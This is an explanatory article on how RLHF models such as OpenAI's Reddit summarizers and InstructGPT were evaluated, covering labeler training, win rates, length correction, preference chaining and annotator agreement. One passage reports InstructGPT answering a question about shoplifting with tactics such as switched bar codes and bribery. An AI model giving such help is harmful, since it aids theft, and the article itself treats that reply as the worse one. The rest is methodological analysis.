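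The labelers' working conditions also changed. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the blog post that accompanied the paper. Hourly pay weakens the incentive to rush, which may have spoiled the 2019 labels. The contractors were onboarded, asked questions in a shared chat room and had one-on-one video calls with the researchers. Throughout the project, the researchers monitored how often the labelers' choices matched their own.

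In each comparison, the labeler read the summaries before seeing the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean, which the researchers called a "naive interpretation". The labeler then read the post and chose between the summaries on the 9-point confidence scale.

Labelers write their interpretation of a summary before reading the post because someone who has read the post will fill gaps in the summary without noticing. "He said no after she told him" is clear to someone who knows what she told him, but nearly useless to anyone else. Writing the interpretation first makes labelers record what a new reader would understand. It also makes it harder for them to choose a summary merely because it repeats a sentence from the post.

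The researchers repeated one comparison over the course of the project to detect drifting standards. The summaries came from the same sources each time, but the result would have changed if labelers had grown stricter or more lenient. The 2019 team had this problem in an early version of its experiment, when labelers rated summaries from 1 to 10 and adjusted their scores to the quality of the current model's output. Asking labelers to choose between two summaries reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because labelers who come to care more about missing details, for example, will start choosing differently.

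After the redesign, the contractors who evaluated the finished models still came from the pool that had supplied the training comparisons, so a model trained on their choices still had an advantage over one that had only imitated Reddit users. Unlike in 2019, however, the researchers had good evidence that the labelers' choices reflected the standard they had been taught. That makes a high win rate more informative, provided the researchers' own idea of a good summary is sound.

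### Results on Reddit posts

Labelers preferred the 1.3B human-feedback model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, and the 6.7B human-feedback model's summaries about 70% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a supervised model with 12 billion parameters to the references 43% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds for these models, the 1.3B model would win about 67% of direct comparisons with the 12B model.

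These figures are well below the 96% in the 2019 study, though the later models were larger and their labels better. The percentages are not comparable, because the judges, the references and the permitted lengths all changed, and the 96% was based on majority votes. Win rates can also be a misleading measure of progress. The model that scored 96% mostly copied sentences, and the researchers themselves preferred the references.

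Stiennon and colleagues also collected ratings of the summaries' accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. The human-feedback models beat the supervised ones on all four, with the largest gains in coverage. These ratings protect against another "smart copier" better than the win rate alone, because a summary that copies a true but unimportant sentence should score high on accuracy and low on coverage.

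The 6.7B RLHF model received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. The supervised model scored close to the references, as one would expect, since it was trained to imitate them. However, its ROUGE score was slightly higher than the RLHF model's.

The 70% win rate was against weak human-written references, since labelers gave fewer than a quarter of them full marks. Reddit users write these summaries quickly, for free, and often for readers who have the post in front of them. The best model's summaries were sometimes inaccurate, and labelers found some fault with more than half of them. OpenAI warned that its models had probably not reached human-level performance, because someone trying to write the best possible summary would do better than the references.

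Huang and colleagues published the first open reproduction of OpenAI's finding that larger models perform better, using Pythia, a family of openly available models. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with four random seeds, and win rates over the reference summaries rose with size. The two larger models also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model.

Huang's team had good reason to repeat each run, because in the 2019 study the Reddit model trained on 60,000 choices won only 40% of comparisons with one trained on 30,000. Ziegler and colleagues attributed such reversals to noise, but found it too expensive to repeat runs with human labelers. Huang's team could afford to repeat them partly because it used another language model, GPT-3.5, as the judge. Its results are therefore good evidence that the training procedure works reliably, but they do not independently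 confirm what people prefer.

### Separating length from quality

The limit of 48 tokens still allowed a smaller length effect. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reported that its models converged to the longest length allowed. The preference was mild in the training comparisons, where Huang and colleagues found a median of 32 tokens for chosen summaries and 30 for rejected ones. But reinforcement learning can turn a small, consistent preference into a large change in behavior, because the model earns extra reward each time it makes a summary a few tokens longer. Huang's team also found summaries of up to 169 tokens in the comparison data, so the limit on the reference summaries did not apply to all of the reward model's training data.

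To estimate how the models would have done at equal length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. If P is the probability that labelers prefer a model's summary to the reference, the regression has the form

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b · log(L / L₀)

where L is the length of the model's summary and L₀ the length of the reference. Each model has its own value of a, which represents its strength apart from length, while b measures how much labelers reward extra length and is the same for all models. When the two summaries are equally long, the length ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the second term disappears. The corrected win rate is then

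P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

Correcting for length lowers the 6.7B human-feedback model's win rate over the references from about 70% to 65%, which means that a is about 0.62. If, for example, the model's summaries were typically a third longer than the references, b would have to be about 0.8 to account for the drop. A summary twice as long as its reference would then win about 76% of the time.

Length matters more in the comparison with supervised training, where it explains about a third of the 6.7B model's lead. The rest is still a large improvement. The length-corrected figures are probably better for judging whether human feedback taught the model to write better summaries, not just longer ones.

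The length correction assumes that extra length helps every model equally, but an extra clause from a good summarizer is likely to contain more useful information than one from a poor summarizer. The correction also depends on comparisons in which the two summaries were about equally long. A model that nearly always writes up to the limit will produce few of these, and most will involve posts whose authors wrote unusually long summaries. Those posts may not be typical.

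It may also correct too much. Ten extra tokens can mention that the couple has a child, or that the deadline is tomorrow, and a labeler who rewards this is judging the content. Since the models improved most in coverage, part of what the regression attributes to length is probably real quality. Whether a reader wants that extra detail depends on what the summary is for, and a 48-token summary is still short. (Later preference data covers answers without such a tight limit, where length can do more damage.)

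### Transfer to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues then tested the Reddit-trained models on CNN/DailyMail without further training. The articles are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and written in a very different style. The models had seen news during pretraining, but all the human comparisons used to train them were of Reddit summaries. If the reward model had learned only the quirks of those summaries, training with it should have helped little on news articles.

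The models had learned to write within Reddit's length limits, so their summaries were too short to compare fairly and directly with the news references. The researchers therefore relied on ratings instead of win rates.

The 6.7B human-feedback model averaged 5.25, only 0.15 points below the news-trained model. After controlling for length, OpenAI reported that labelers also rated the human-feedback model's summaries above the references.

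A rough calculation is consistent with this. The human-feedback model's summaries were on average 139 characters shorter than the references. If its score rose with length at the rate estimated for articles' opening sentences, 0.34 points per 100 characters, matching the references' length would raise it from 5.25 to about 5.7, compared with 5.54 for the references. At the length of the news-trained model's summaries, it would score just under 5.7, compared with 5.4 for that model. Both leads depend on the model having something useful to add, which the experiment did not test, and without the adjustment it scores below both. Its gain of 0.84 points over the supervised Reddit model, before any adjustment, is the firmer result. It shows that some of what the model learned from comparisons applied to a kind of text on which it had received no human feedback.

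### Better data or better training

The comparison with the supervised models was unfair in one important respect. Those models imitated summaries that Reddit users had written without pay, while the human-feedback models also benefited from months of paid, closely supervised judgments. The researchers could have paid the same contractors to write excellent summaries and trained a model on those summaries. That model might have done nearly as well, which would mean that most of the improvement came from better data rather than from comparisons and reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledged that it skipped this test because of the cost.

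Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize novels by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries. On the passages, they tested whether labelers' effort was better spent writing summaries for the model to imitate or comparing the model's own summaries for reinforcement learning. The two were about equally effective at 5,000 to 10,000 written summaries. Beyond 10,000 to 20,000, collecting more comparisons improved the model far more than collecting more written summaries, and each comparison took labelers about a third as long as writing a summary.

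The Reddit project was probably large enough for comparisons to be a better use of labor than written summaries. The released training set that Huang and colleagues used has 92,858 comparisons. If writing a Reddit summary takes three times as long as comparing two, the same labor would have produced about 31,000 summaries. This suggests that the human-feedback model would have beaten a model trained on those summaries, though by less than it beat the model it was actually compared with. The evidence from the book study is indirect, since passages from novels are harder to summarize than Reddit posts and the ratio of working times may differ. Reinforcement learning in that study also generally started from a model that had already imitated human summaries, so the result concerns how to use additional labor once a team has some written examples, and does not suggest that comparisons can replace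 written examples altogether.

The range of subjects was also narrow. About two-thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and more than half came from a single forum, r/relationships. A typical post there describes a couple, a conflict and a decision, and a good summary has to include all three. A reward model trained on labelers' comparisons of thousands of such summaries learns much more about personal dilemmas than about, say, technical instructions or legal arguments. The news results are reassuring, but they cover only one other kind of text.

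OpenAI's researchers defined a good summary themselves and trained labelers to apply that definition. They considered this fairly straightforward for summaries. For tasks where people might disagree about how a model should behave, they advised against treating researchers' own labels as the standard and recommended hiring labelers from the groups the technology would affect.

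## Head-to-head comparisons in instruction following: InstructGPT and GPT-3

In the Reddit experiments, every post came with a summary by its author, so the researchers could compare their models' summaries with it and at least compute ROUGE. Most of the requests InstructGPT handled came with no such reference text. When labelers sorted customers' prompts by purpose for Ouyang and colleagues, 45.6% were for open-ended generation, such as a story or an advertisement, and 11.2% were for brainstorming. Summarization, the subject of the earlier studies, made up 4.2%.

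One illustrative prompt asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. Labelers can write a good answer to this, and they wrote thousands of answers to prompts for the SFT stage. But two good versions of the story may share little beyond "bear", "seal" and "beach", so measuring one's overlap with the other is almost useless for judging its quality.

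### How the test worked

The main test set had 3,196 prompts, all from customers whose prompts the researchers had kept out of training. They divided the data by customer because someone building a product may send the same template hundreds of times with different text inserted. If a template appeared in both training and testing, a model could do well because it had trained on it. The test set averaged 1.81 prompts per customer, so it covered nearly 1,800 customers. Most prompts were short, with a median of 49 tokens.

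The customers who wrote the prompts were not typical of the public. OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, and their prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, rather than from finished products. Labelers had to guess what each customer wanted, and they marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts.

Labelers rated and then ranked all the outputs for each prompt, and the researchers calculated how often each model's output beat the 175B SFT baseline's. They also compared a few pairs of models directly.

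In the final evaluation, labelers had to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, the reverse of the order used in training. They could still rank a much more helpful output higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medicine or lending. For borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

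The change of standard can reverse which answer is preferred. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the largest InstructGPT model suggested poorly monitored shelves, switched bar codes and bribery. GPT-3 produced only more questions, including one about getting away with murder. InstructGPT's answer is better by the training standard, but GPT-3's useless reply should probably rank higher in the final evaluation.

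Such cases were probably too rare to affect the overall win rates much. OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), reports that sexual content, violent content and encouragement of abuse were equally uncommon in both models' outputs. The new emphasis on truthfulness could have affected many more comparisons, since any factual answer can contain an error.

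### What labelers preferred

The table gives the published win rates for 175-billion-parameter models, with 95% intervals. The "FLAN model" and "T0 model" are versions of GPT-3 that the researchers trained on public datasets, described below.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first model |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 with worked examples | 71 ± 4% |
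| InstructGPT against the SFT baseline | 73.4 ± 2% |
| InstructGPT against the FLAN model | 78 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT against the T0 model | 79 ± 4% |
| FLAN model against the SFT baseline | 29.8 ± 2% |
| T0 model against the SFT baseline | 26.8 ± 2% |

These are large differences, and labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

The published samples show that GPT-3 sometimes lost by continuing the prompt instead of following the instruction. When asked to turn a recipe for stuffed zucchini into a shopping list, it wrote the recipe's missing last step, baking the dish at 350 degrees. When given a definition of "serendipity" and asked to use the word in a sentence, it wrote three more definitions, each followed by the same request. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue web text, and both replies are reasonable continuations, but neither does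 what the user asked.

InstructGPT's shopping list began with the same baking instruction, then gave quantities that appeared nowhere in the recipe and listed cheese twice. A customer could still have shopped with it, and that difference counts in its favor in a ranking, however many faults remain.

### A small model against a large one

In the paper's best-known result, labelers preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to outputs from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The abstract and OpenAI's announcement both report this preference without giving a percentage. The 85% and 71% figures come from direct comparisons with the largest InstructGPT model.

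The published evidence for the small model is a chart of each model's win rate against the 175B SFT baseline. The 1.3B InstructGPT model did better against this baseline than the 175B GPT-3 did, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Labelers would therefore very likely prefer the small model in a direct comparison too. This isn't proof, because preferences can form cycles, and it doesn't establish the size of the lead. Outside researchers can't calculate the size of the lead either, because Ouyang and colleagues did not provide the code and data needed to reproduce the main results, according to the checklist attached to the conference version of their paper.

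If the claim is right, a labeler would more often choose the small model's answer to a typical request from these customers. This doesn't mean that the small model knows more or can do more. In the same paper, the larger model is well ahead on most benchmarks when both are tested without worked examples.

| Benchmark | Task | Measure | 1.3B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation | Accuracy | 55.2% | 78.1% |
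| SQuADv2 | Answer questions about a passage, if it contains the answer | F1 | 45.5 | 64.3 |
| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | F1 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| WMT 2015 | Translate French into English | BLEU | 25.8 | 38.9 |

Some of these gaps reflect performance that the small model lost during RLHF, but HellaSwag isolates the effect of size fairly well, because GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters scored 54.9% on it, almost the same as InstructGPT at that size. The training made labelers prefer the small model's answers but barely changed its HellaSwag score. On TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness with questions that invite common misconceptions, human judges found the 1.3B InstructGPT model slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models improved.

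OpenAI describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that prompts alone did not reliably bring out. In one example, the researchers showed both models code for calculating binomial coefficients and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options and no answer, though it answered the question about half the time when they sampled it repeatedly. A person who needs one answer will judge such a model harshly, even if another attempt might have answered the question.

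The amount of computation used in training supports the same conclusion. Ouyang and colleagues used 60 petaflop/s-days to train the largest InstructGPT model, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second sustained for a day.) So little training is unlikely to add much knowledge, but it can change which of several possible continuations the model produces.

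The paper concludes from these results that investing more in alignment would be more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers submitted. That was a fair reading in early 2022, but much of the gain came from fixing one large fault, GPT-3's tendency to treat an instruction as text to continue. After a developer fixes that fault, more of the same training has less to correct, and model size may matter more again.

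Judges also preferred larger models when the task was close to ordinary text continuation. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), annotators read stories that four sizes of GPT-3 had written from the same prompts. When they compared the systems as a whole, they significantly preferred each version to the next smaller one. Their ratings of individual stories revealed only two of the five preference patterns that the researchers expected. This partly supports the decision to make rankings the main result for InstructGPT, though comparing whole systems also differs from ranking outputs to a single prompt.

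A more recent experiment gave a similar result with a smaller difference in model size. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), researchers ranked three models' answers to 50 requests from WildBench, a collection of difficult user queries, without knowing which model wrote each answer. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained to reason before answering, won at least 60% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The larger model had already been instruction-trained, so this was a fairer comparison than the one with GPT-3. Still, a 60% win rate on 50 prompts has a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The researchers also noticed that the 70B model often wrote very short answers, such as a bare list when asked for places to visit, which helped it on some mathematics problems but hurt it overall. As with InstructGPT, the rankings partly reflected how much of an answer each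 model gave.

### Prompting, imitation and reinforcement learning

InstructGPT differs from GPT-3 in several ways, so the 85% win rate doesn't show which part of the training mattered. The paper's main chart helps by including the intermediate models. From lowest to highest win rate against the baseline, the order is plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with worked examples, the SFT model and the PPO models. Labelers preferred PPO-ptx, which mixes pretraining text into the PPO stage, about as often as PPO without it.

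The worked examples were a fixed prefix placed before each instruction to show GPT-3 how to follow one. Two of the researchers competed to write it. Each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitted two candidates, and they chose the one that earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on a separate set of prompts. With this prefix, InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71%. In log odds, the scale on which Bradley–Terry differences add up, it fell from 1.73 to 0.90, so two hours of prompt writing removed about half of InstructGPT's measured lead. A longer search might have removed more, although the researchers had reason to expect limits, since the same prefix has to suit every request, from a poem to a sentiment classifier.

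InstructGPT also beat the SFT baseline 73.4% of the time, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models were trained on different prompts. Of the roughly 12,700 prompts used for supervised training, labelers wrote 11,295 and customers only 1,430. The PPO stage used 31,144 prompts, all from customers, and most of the comparisons used to train the reward model were also for customers' prompts. Since the test prompts came from customers too, InstructGPT's training included many more prompts like them than the baseline's did.

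The demonstrations were also short, with a median answer of 18 tokens for prompts written by labelers and 39 for customers' prompts. A model trained to imitate them may learn to answer tersely even when the user wants a full page. The researchers also trained the baseline for 16 passes over the demonstrations, but started InstructGPT's PPO training from a different version, trained for only two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. The 73.4% therefore measures the benefit of the whole second half of the process, including new prompts and tens of thousands of rankings. An SFT model trained on more answers to customers' own prompts would probably have narrowed the gap.

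The measured benefit of supervised training seems to depend on the opponent. The chart, which uses the SFT model as the opponent, places SFT above GPT-3 with worked examples, which suggests that supervised training improves on prompting. Direct comparisons with InstructGPT show no clear advantage. The SFT model won 26.6% of the time and GPT-3 with worked examples won 29%, a difference within the margin of error. A single list of how many points each stage contributed would hide this dependence on the opponent.

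### Fairness to GPT-3

The main test prompts suited InstructGPT, which accepts a plain request such as "Write a detailed reply". GPT-3 users had learned to write text for the model to continue. A user who wanted baby names might type "Baby name ideas for a boy:" followed by a numbered list with the first two names filled in. To classify a tweet, the user would paste in several tweets with their labels and leave the last label blank. GPT-3 does much better with such prompts because the right answer is also the most likely continuation.

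Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts written for GPT-3 and found no significant change in the results, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than before. They left out the version of GPT-3 with added examples because the users who wrote these prompts had already included whatever help they thought GPT-3 needed. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 on these prompts, whether or not they had supplied training data. This is the best evidence that InstructGPT's advantage did not come only from prompt format.

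The rerun doesn't remove all of InstructGPT's advantages. Labelers applied the same guiding principle about a helpful customer assistant, which suits a model trained to behave like one. Some GPT-3 prompts are the opening of a story, and a writer who wants a surprising next paragraph may not want an assistant's version of it. The researchers also chose the final PPO models partly by labelers' ratings, but chose the SFT model and GPT-3's worked examples by reward-model score. Choosing by human ratings gives a model a slightly better chance in a test of human preferences. These advantages seem too small to overturn an 85% win rate, but they could account for a few points of it.

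Whether the comparison is fair also depends on the question being asked. A customer choosing a model in January 2022 needed to know which one gave better answers to the prompts customers actually wrote, and the two tests measure that directly. The match isn't exact even here, because the models OpenAI had put on sale used the same human feedback but a slightly different training method. For a researcher asking what GPT-3 could do with the best possible prompting, the tests give only a lower bound, because they relied on two hours of prompt writing and on customers' own prompting habits.

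### Training on public datasets instead

Plain GPT-3 had no instruction training, so a harder test is whether InstructGPT beats models trained to follow instructions more cheaply, without new human feedback. Such models can be trained on FLAN or T0, two large collections of public language datasets that other researchers had assembled by 2021. Each item in these collections comes with a written instruction, and most of the tasks, such as classification and question answering, have answers that are easy to score automatically.

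Ouyang and colleagues trained 175B GPT-3 models on roughly a million examples from each collection. They used their reward model to choose the best version of each, which should have favored versions the labelers would like. For the FLAN model, the reward stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so longer training would probably not have helped.

The SFT baseline, trained on about 13,000 demonstrations, beat the FLAN model about 70% of the time and the T0 model about 73% of the time. Training on a small set of examples that resembled customers' requests worked better than training on a set nearly 80 times as large that did not. The researchers explain that public datasets concentrate on tasks that can be scored automatically, which made up only a small part of what customers wanted. A model trained mostly to produce labels and short answers will struggle with requests such as writing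 a story. The researchers add that public datasets lack the variety of real requests.

This result is specific to the test prompts. The public datasets contain far more examples of classification and short factual questions than the demonstrations did, and the paper suggests that the most broadly capable model would be trained on both kinds of data.

### Why win rates do not chain

The FLAN and T0 comparisons also test the Bradley–Terry model, because the paper reports both win rates against the baseline and direct results. InstructGPT beat the baseline 73.4% of the time, so its odds were 0.734/0.266, or 2.76. The FLAN model's odds were 0.298/0.702, or 0.42. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of 6.5, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time. The same calculation gives 88% for the T0 model. In direct comparisons, labelers preferred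 InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

Both predictions are too high by about nine points, and chance alone is a poor explanation. Carrying the baseline results' margins of error through the calculation gives a predicted range of about 85% to 88% for the FLAN model, while the direct result has a range of 74% to 82%. For the T0 model, the predicted range is 87% to 90% and the direct range is 75% to 83%.

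Ties could account for some of the gap, depending on how the researchers counted them. They dropped ties when training the reward model, but the paper doesn't specify how they handled ties in the win rates. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a paper on training models to write very long texts, counts each tie as half a win. It reports that human annotators tended to call a tie when the differences were subtle, which slightly lowered the winning model's rate.

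If ties counted as half a win, they would explain little of the gap between the predicted and observed win rates, because they would also pull the win rates against the baseline towards 50%. In a standard extension of Bradley–Terry that allows ties, if equally good models tie a fifth of the time, InstructGPT's predicted win rate against the FLAN model falls by less than half a percentage point. Ties matter more if the researchers counted only outright wins. If labelers tied 10% of comparisons in each pairing, giving half credit for those ties would raise InstructGPT's score against the baseline to 78.4%, the FLAN model's to 34.8%, and InstructGPT's direct score against the FLAN model to 83%. The prediction would still be 87%, so this would close about half of the gap.

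A mixture of easy and hard prompts could account for the whole gap. For example, the three models might write very similar answers on half of the prompts, while on the other half InstructGPT is far better than the SFT model, which is far better than the FLAN model. The numbers below are invented, and Bradley–Terry holds exactly within each half.

| Comparison | Similar answers | Very different answers | All prompts |
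|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT against SFT | 55% | 92% | 73.5% |
| SFT against FLAN | 53% | 87% | 70% |
| InstructGPT against FLAN | 58% | 99% | 78% |

The averages are close to all three published figures. On the second half of the prompts, InstructGPT beats the SFT model nearly every time, so it can win only slightly more often against a weaker opponent. On the first half, even the weaker opponent does almost as well. Chaining the averages as if every prompt were alike therefore predicts too many wins against the weaker opponent.

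This is a plausible conjecture, because the FLAN model was trained on short factual tasks and would fall furthest behind on open-ended ones, but the paper doesn't publish win rates by type of prompt for these pairs. In another test, reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4's win rate ranged from 49.3% to 76.6% across eight subject categories.

That study also found that comparing models through common opponents sometimes understated a difference instead of exaggerating it. In mathematics and coding, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had similar overall win rates because both failed some of the hard questions, but GPT-4 was clearly better when judges compared the two directly. A chained estimate based on mixed prompts can therefore be too high or too low. In the invented example, the gaps between models were largest on the same prompts. If InstructGPT had improved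 on the SFT model mainly on prompts where the SFT and FLAN models were equal, the direct win rate could have been higher than predicted.

Differences between the samples may have contributed too. The margins of error imply roughly 1,900 comparisons between InstructGPT and the baseline, but only about 400 between InstructGPT and the FLAN model. If the smaller set contained more prompts on which all models do well, or if different labelers judged it, the win rates would differ for reasons unrelated to the models. OpenAI also revised the labeling instructions during the project, so labelers may have applied different standards in different months.

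Instead of relying on a single baseline, evaluators can compare many pairs of models and fit one scale to all the results. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic researchers had contractors hold conversations in which two models answered each message, then converted the win rates into Elo scores, where a lead of 100 points means a 64% win rate. This method uses all the evidence and makes the scores less dependent on one opponent, but it still assumes that each model has a single strength. Fitting the three results for InstructGPT, the SFT model and the FLAN model this way, weighted by their apparent sample sizes, gives InstructGPT a win rate of about 85% over the FLAN model. This is higher than the 78% from the direct comparison because the other two results pull the estimate up.

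The same problem affects the 1.3B model, whose lead over the 175B GPT-3 appears only as a difference between two win rates against the SFT baseline. The FLAN and T0 results suggest that such a difference usually indicates the correct winner, since InstructGPT beat both models, but a head-to-head win rate calculated from it could be about ten points too high.

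## How far human judges agree, and whose preferences are counted

Two people comparing the same pair of outputs often pick different winners. In both OpenAI studies, most training comparisons came from a single labeler, because a second opinion costs as much as a new comparison. Many of the recorded choices would therefore have been different if someone else had made them. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two judges choose the same output. Two people guessing at random would agree half the time.

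| Judges | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers, summarization study | Training data | 72% |
| A labeler and a researcher, summarization study | Pairs from the 1.3B supervised model | 77% |
| Two researchers, summarization study | Pairs from the 1.3B supervised model | 73% |
| Two training labelers, InstructGPT | Outputs for many kinds of request | 72.6% |
| Two held-out labelers, InstructGPT | Outputs for many kinds of request | 77.3% |

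Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent, which probably raises their agreement rates a little. Labelers agreed with researchers slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other, but the researchers' figure has a standard error of four points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The labelers had evidently learned to apply the researchers' standard about as consistently as the researchers did. In the final evaluation on Reddit posts, labelers agreed with researchers, and with each other, 73% of the time.

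Agreement varied widely around these averages. The least proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two summaries from the same RLHF model. The best labelers reached about 85% on the easiest pairs, which compared a supervised model's summary with the reference summary. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the pair, and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed.

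That last figure suggests that much of the disagreement came from missed details or different readings of the instructions, which discussion can fix. But it may overstate how much real agreement discussion produces, because colleagues sometimes converge when one of them gives way, and these colleagues had written the standard together. Strangers who wanted different things from a summary might still disagree after a long discussion.

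### How errors shrink a win rate

The error model behind the earlier estimate of ROUGE's agreement with labelers also shows what an agreement rate of 73% could mean for a win rate. If each judge independently picks the better output with probability q, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 73% implies that q is about 0.84. If a model's output really is better on a share T of the pairs, judges will report

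observed win rate = qT + (1 − q)(1 − T)

A true win rate of 70% then appears as about 64%, and a true 100% appears as 84%. Errors of this kind move every win rate about a third of the way towards 50%. Collecting more comparisons only narrows the margin of error around the 64%. On these assumptions, the errors can't put the wrong model ahead, but they do make published win rates understate real differences. The 6.7B summarizer's 70% against the reference summaries would correspond to a true win rate of about 79%.

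Asking several people to judge the same pair does reduce the error. The majority of three independent judges is right with probability

q²(3 − 2q)

For the 2020 training data, an agreement rate of 72% gives a q of about 0.83, meaning that each labeler is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. If researchers are also right 83% of the time, they should agree with a single labeler 72% of the time and with the majority about 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on the part of their data with enough shared comparisons, and agreement rose from 72% to 77%.

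Despite that gain, they usually collected one label per comparison to cover more summaries. The error model supports their choice. Suppose a model's true win rate is 60% and the budget covers 900 votes. With one vote on each of 900 pairs, the expected result is 56.8%, which is 4.1 standard errors above 50%. With three votes on each of 300 pairs, the majority's expected result is 58.6%, which is closer to 60% but only 3.0 standard errors above 50%. Single votes therefore give stronger evidence of which model is ahead for the same number of votes. However, they don't show which prompts divide people, and Ouyang and colleagues list this among the limitations of InstructGPT.

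### Where the error model fails

The model fits the majority-vote result well but is hard to reconcile with InstructGPT's best-known win rate. An agreement rate of 72.6% implies a ceiling on win rates of just under 84%, yet labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. The three-point margin of error includes the ceiling, but even a win rate of 84% would mean that InstructGPT gave the better answer to every prompt. It is much more likely that these pairs were easier to judge than the average pair in the study, since many of the study's pairs would have compared fairly similar models.

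Difficulty also varies widely from pair to pair. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from the 2020 summarization data, each with 22 votes. Two summaries of a post about a road trip split the vote 11 to 11, while all 22 votes went to the same summary of a post about dating a married man. If every vote had an 83% chance of being right, an even split would occur about once in 3,500 pairs and a unanimous vote about once in 57. Gooding and Mansoor chose these examples for their contrast, so they aren't a fair test of whether one error rate fits all pairs, but one rate describes these two poorly.

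An agreement rate alone isn't enough to correct a win rate for judges' errors, because the correction also depends on how the errors are spread across pairs. Suppose that half of all pairs are so close that judges pick at random, and that judges are right 98% of the time on the other half. Judges would again agree with each other on 73% of all pairs. A model with an observed win rate of 70% must then be better on about 92% of the clear pairs. If the close pairs count as ties, its true win rate is about 71%, so the observed figure needs almost no correction. With errors spread evenly over all pairs, the same agreement rate and observed win rate implied a true win rate of 79%.

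Discarding the contested pairs doesn't clearly improve training either. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons, chosen for high agreement, for low agreement, for a spread of agreement levels, or at random. The set with a spread of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate. Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still improved the reward model, and that leaving out the workers with the poorest agreement did not help.

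The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, because judges share biases. Suppose that on 10% of pairs some irrelevant feature leads every judge to the wrong choice. The judges agree on all of those pairs, so an overall agreement rate of 73% requires only 70% agreement on the rest. The average judge is then right about 73% of the time instead of 84%. A majority vote can't correct mistakes that everyone makes. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy without a separate check on the judges' standard.

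Not every disagreement involves a mistake. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) examined a large public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. They scored the comparisons with eight reward models, then drew 160 with different levels of support from those models. Three annotators judged these again and explained every answer. They could also choose "both are good" or "both are bad".

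Some of the original labels were wrong. In one conversation, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the original labeler preferred the reply that suggested board games again. Such mistakes explained 64% of the cases in which all eight reward models and most of the new annotators opposed the original choice, but only 2% of the cases in which the annotators disagreed among themselves. Of these disagreements, 37% came from different thresholds for calling a response helpful or harmful, 29% from different criteria, and 28% from questions whose answer depends on the user. For example, if one reply to a request for travel advice suggests shopping and another suggests a visit to the zoo, the better reply depends on what the traveler enjoys. The researchers sorted the cases by hand and the sample was small, but these limitations don't easily explain a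 difference as large as 64% versus 2%.

When judges disagree because of taste, correcting for errors makes the win rate less accurate. If 64% of people prefer one of two answers, the win rate should be reported as 64%, and raising it to 70% would treat the minority's preference as a mistake. But the figure describes the people who judged, and a different group might produce a different win rate.

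### Who the judges were

OpenAI selected labelers partly for their agreement with its researchers. In the summarization study, new labelers completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the lowest performers. Some of the 72% agreement is therefore due to this selection, and a random group of readers might have agreed less.

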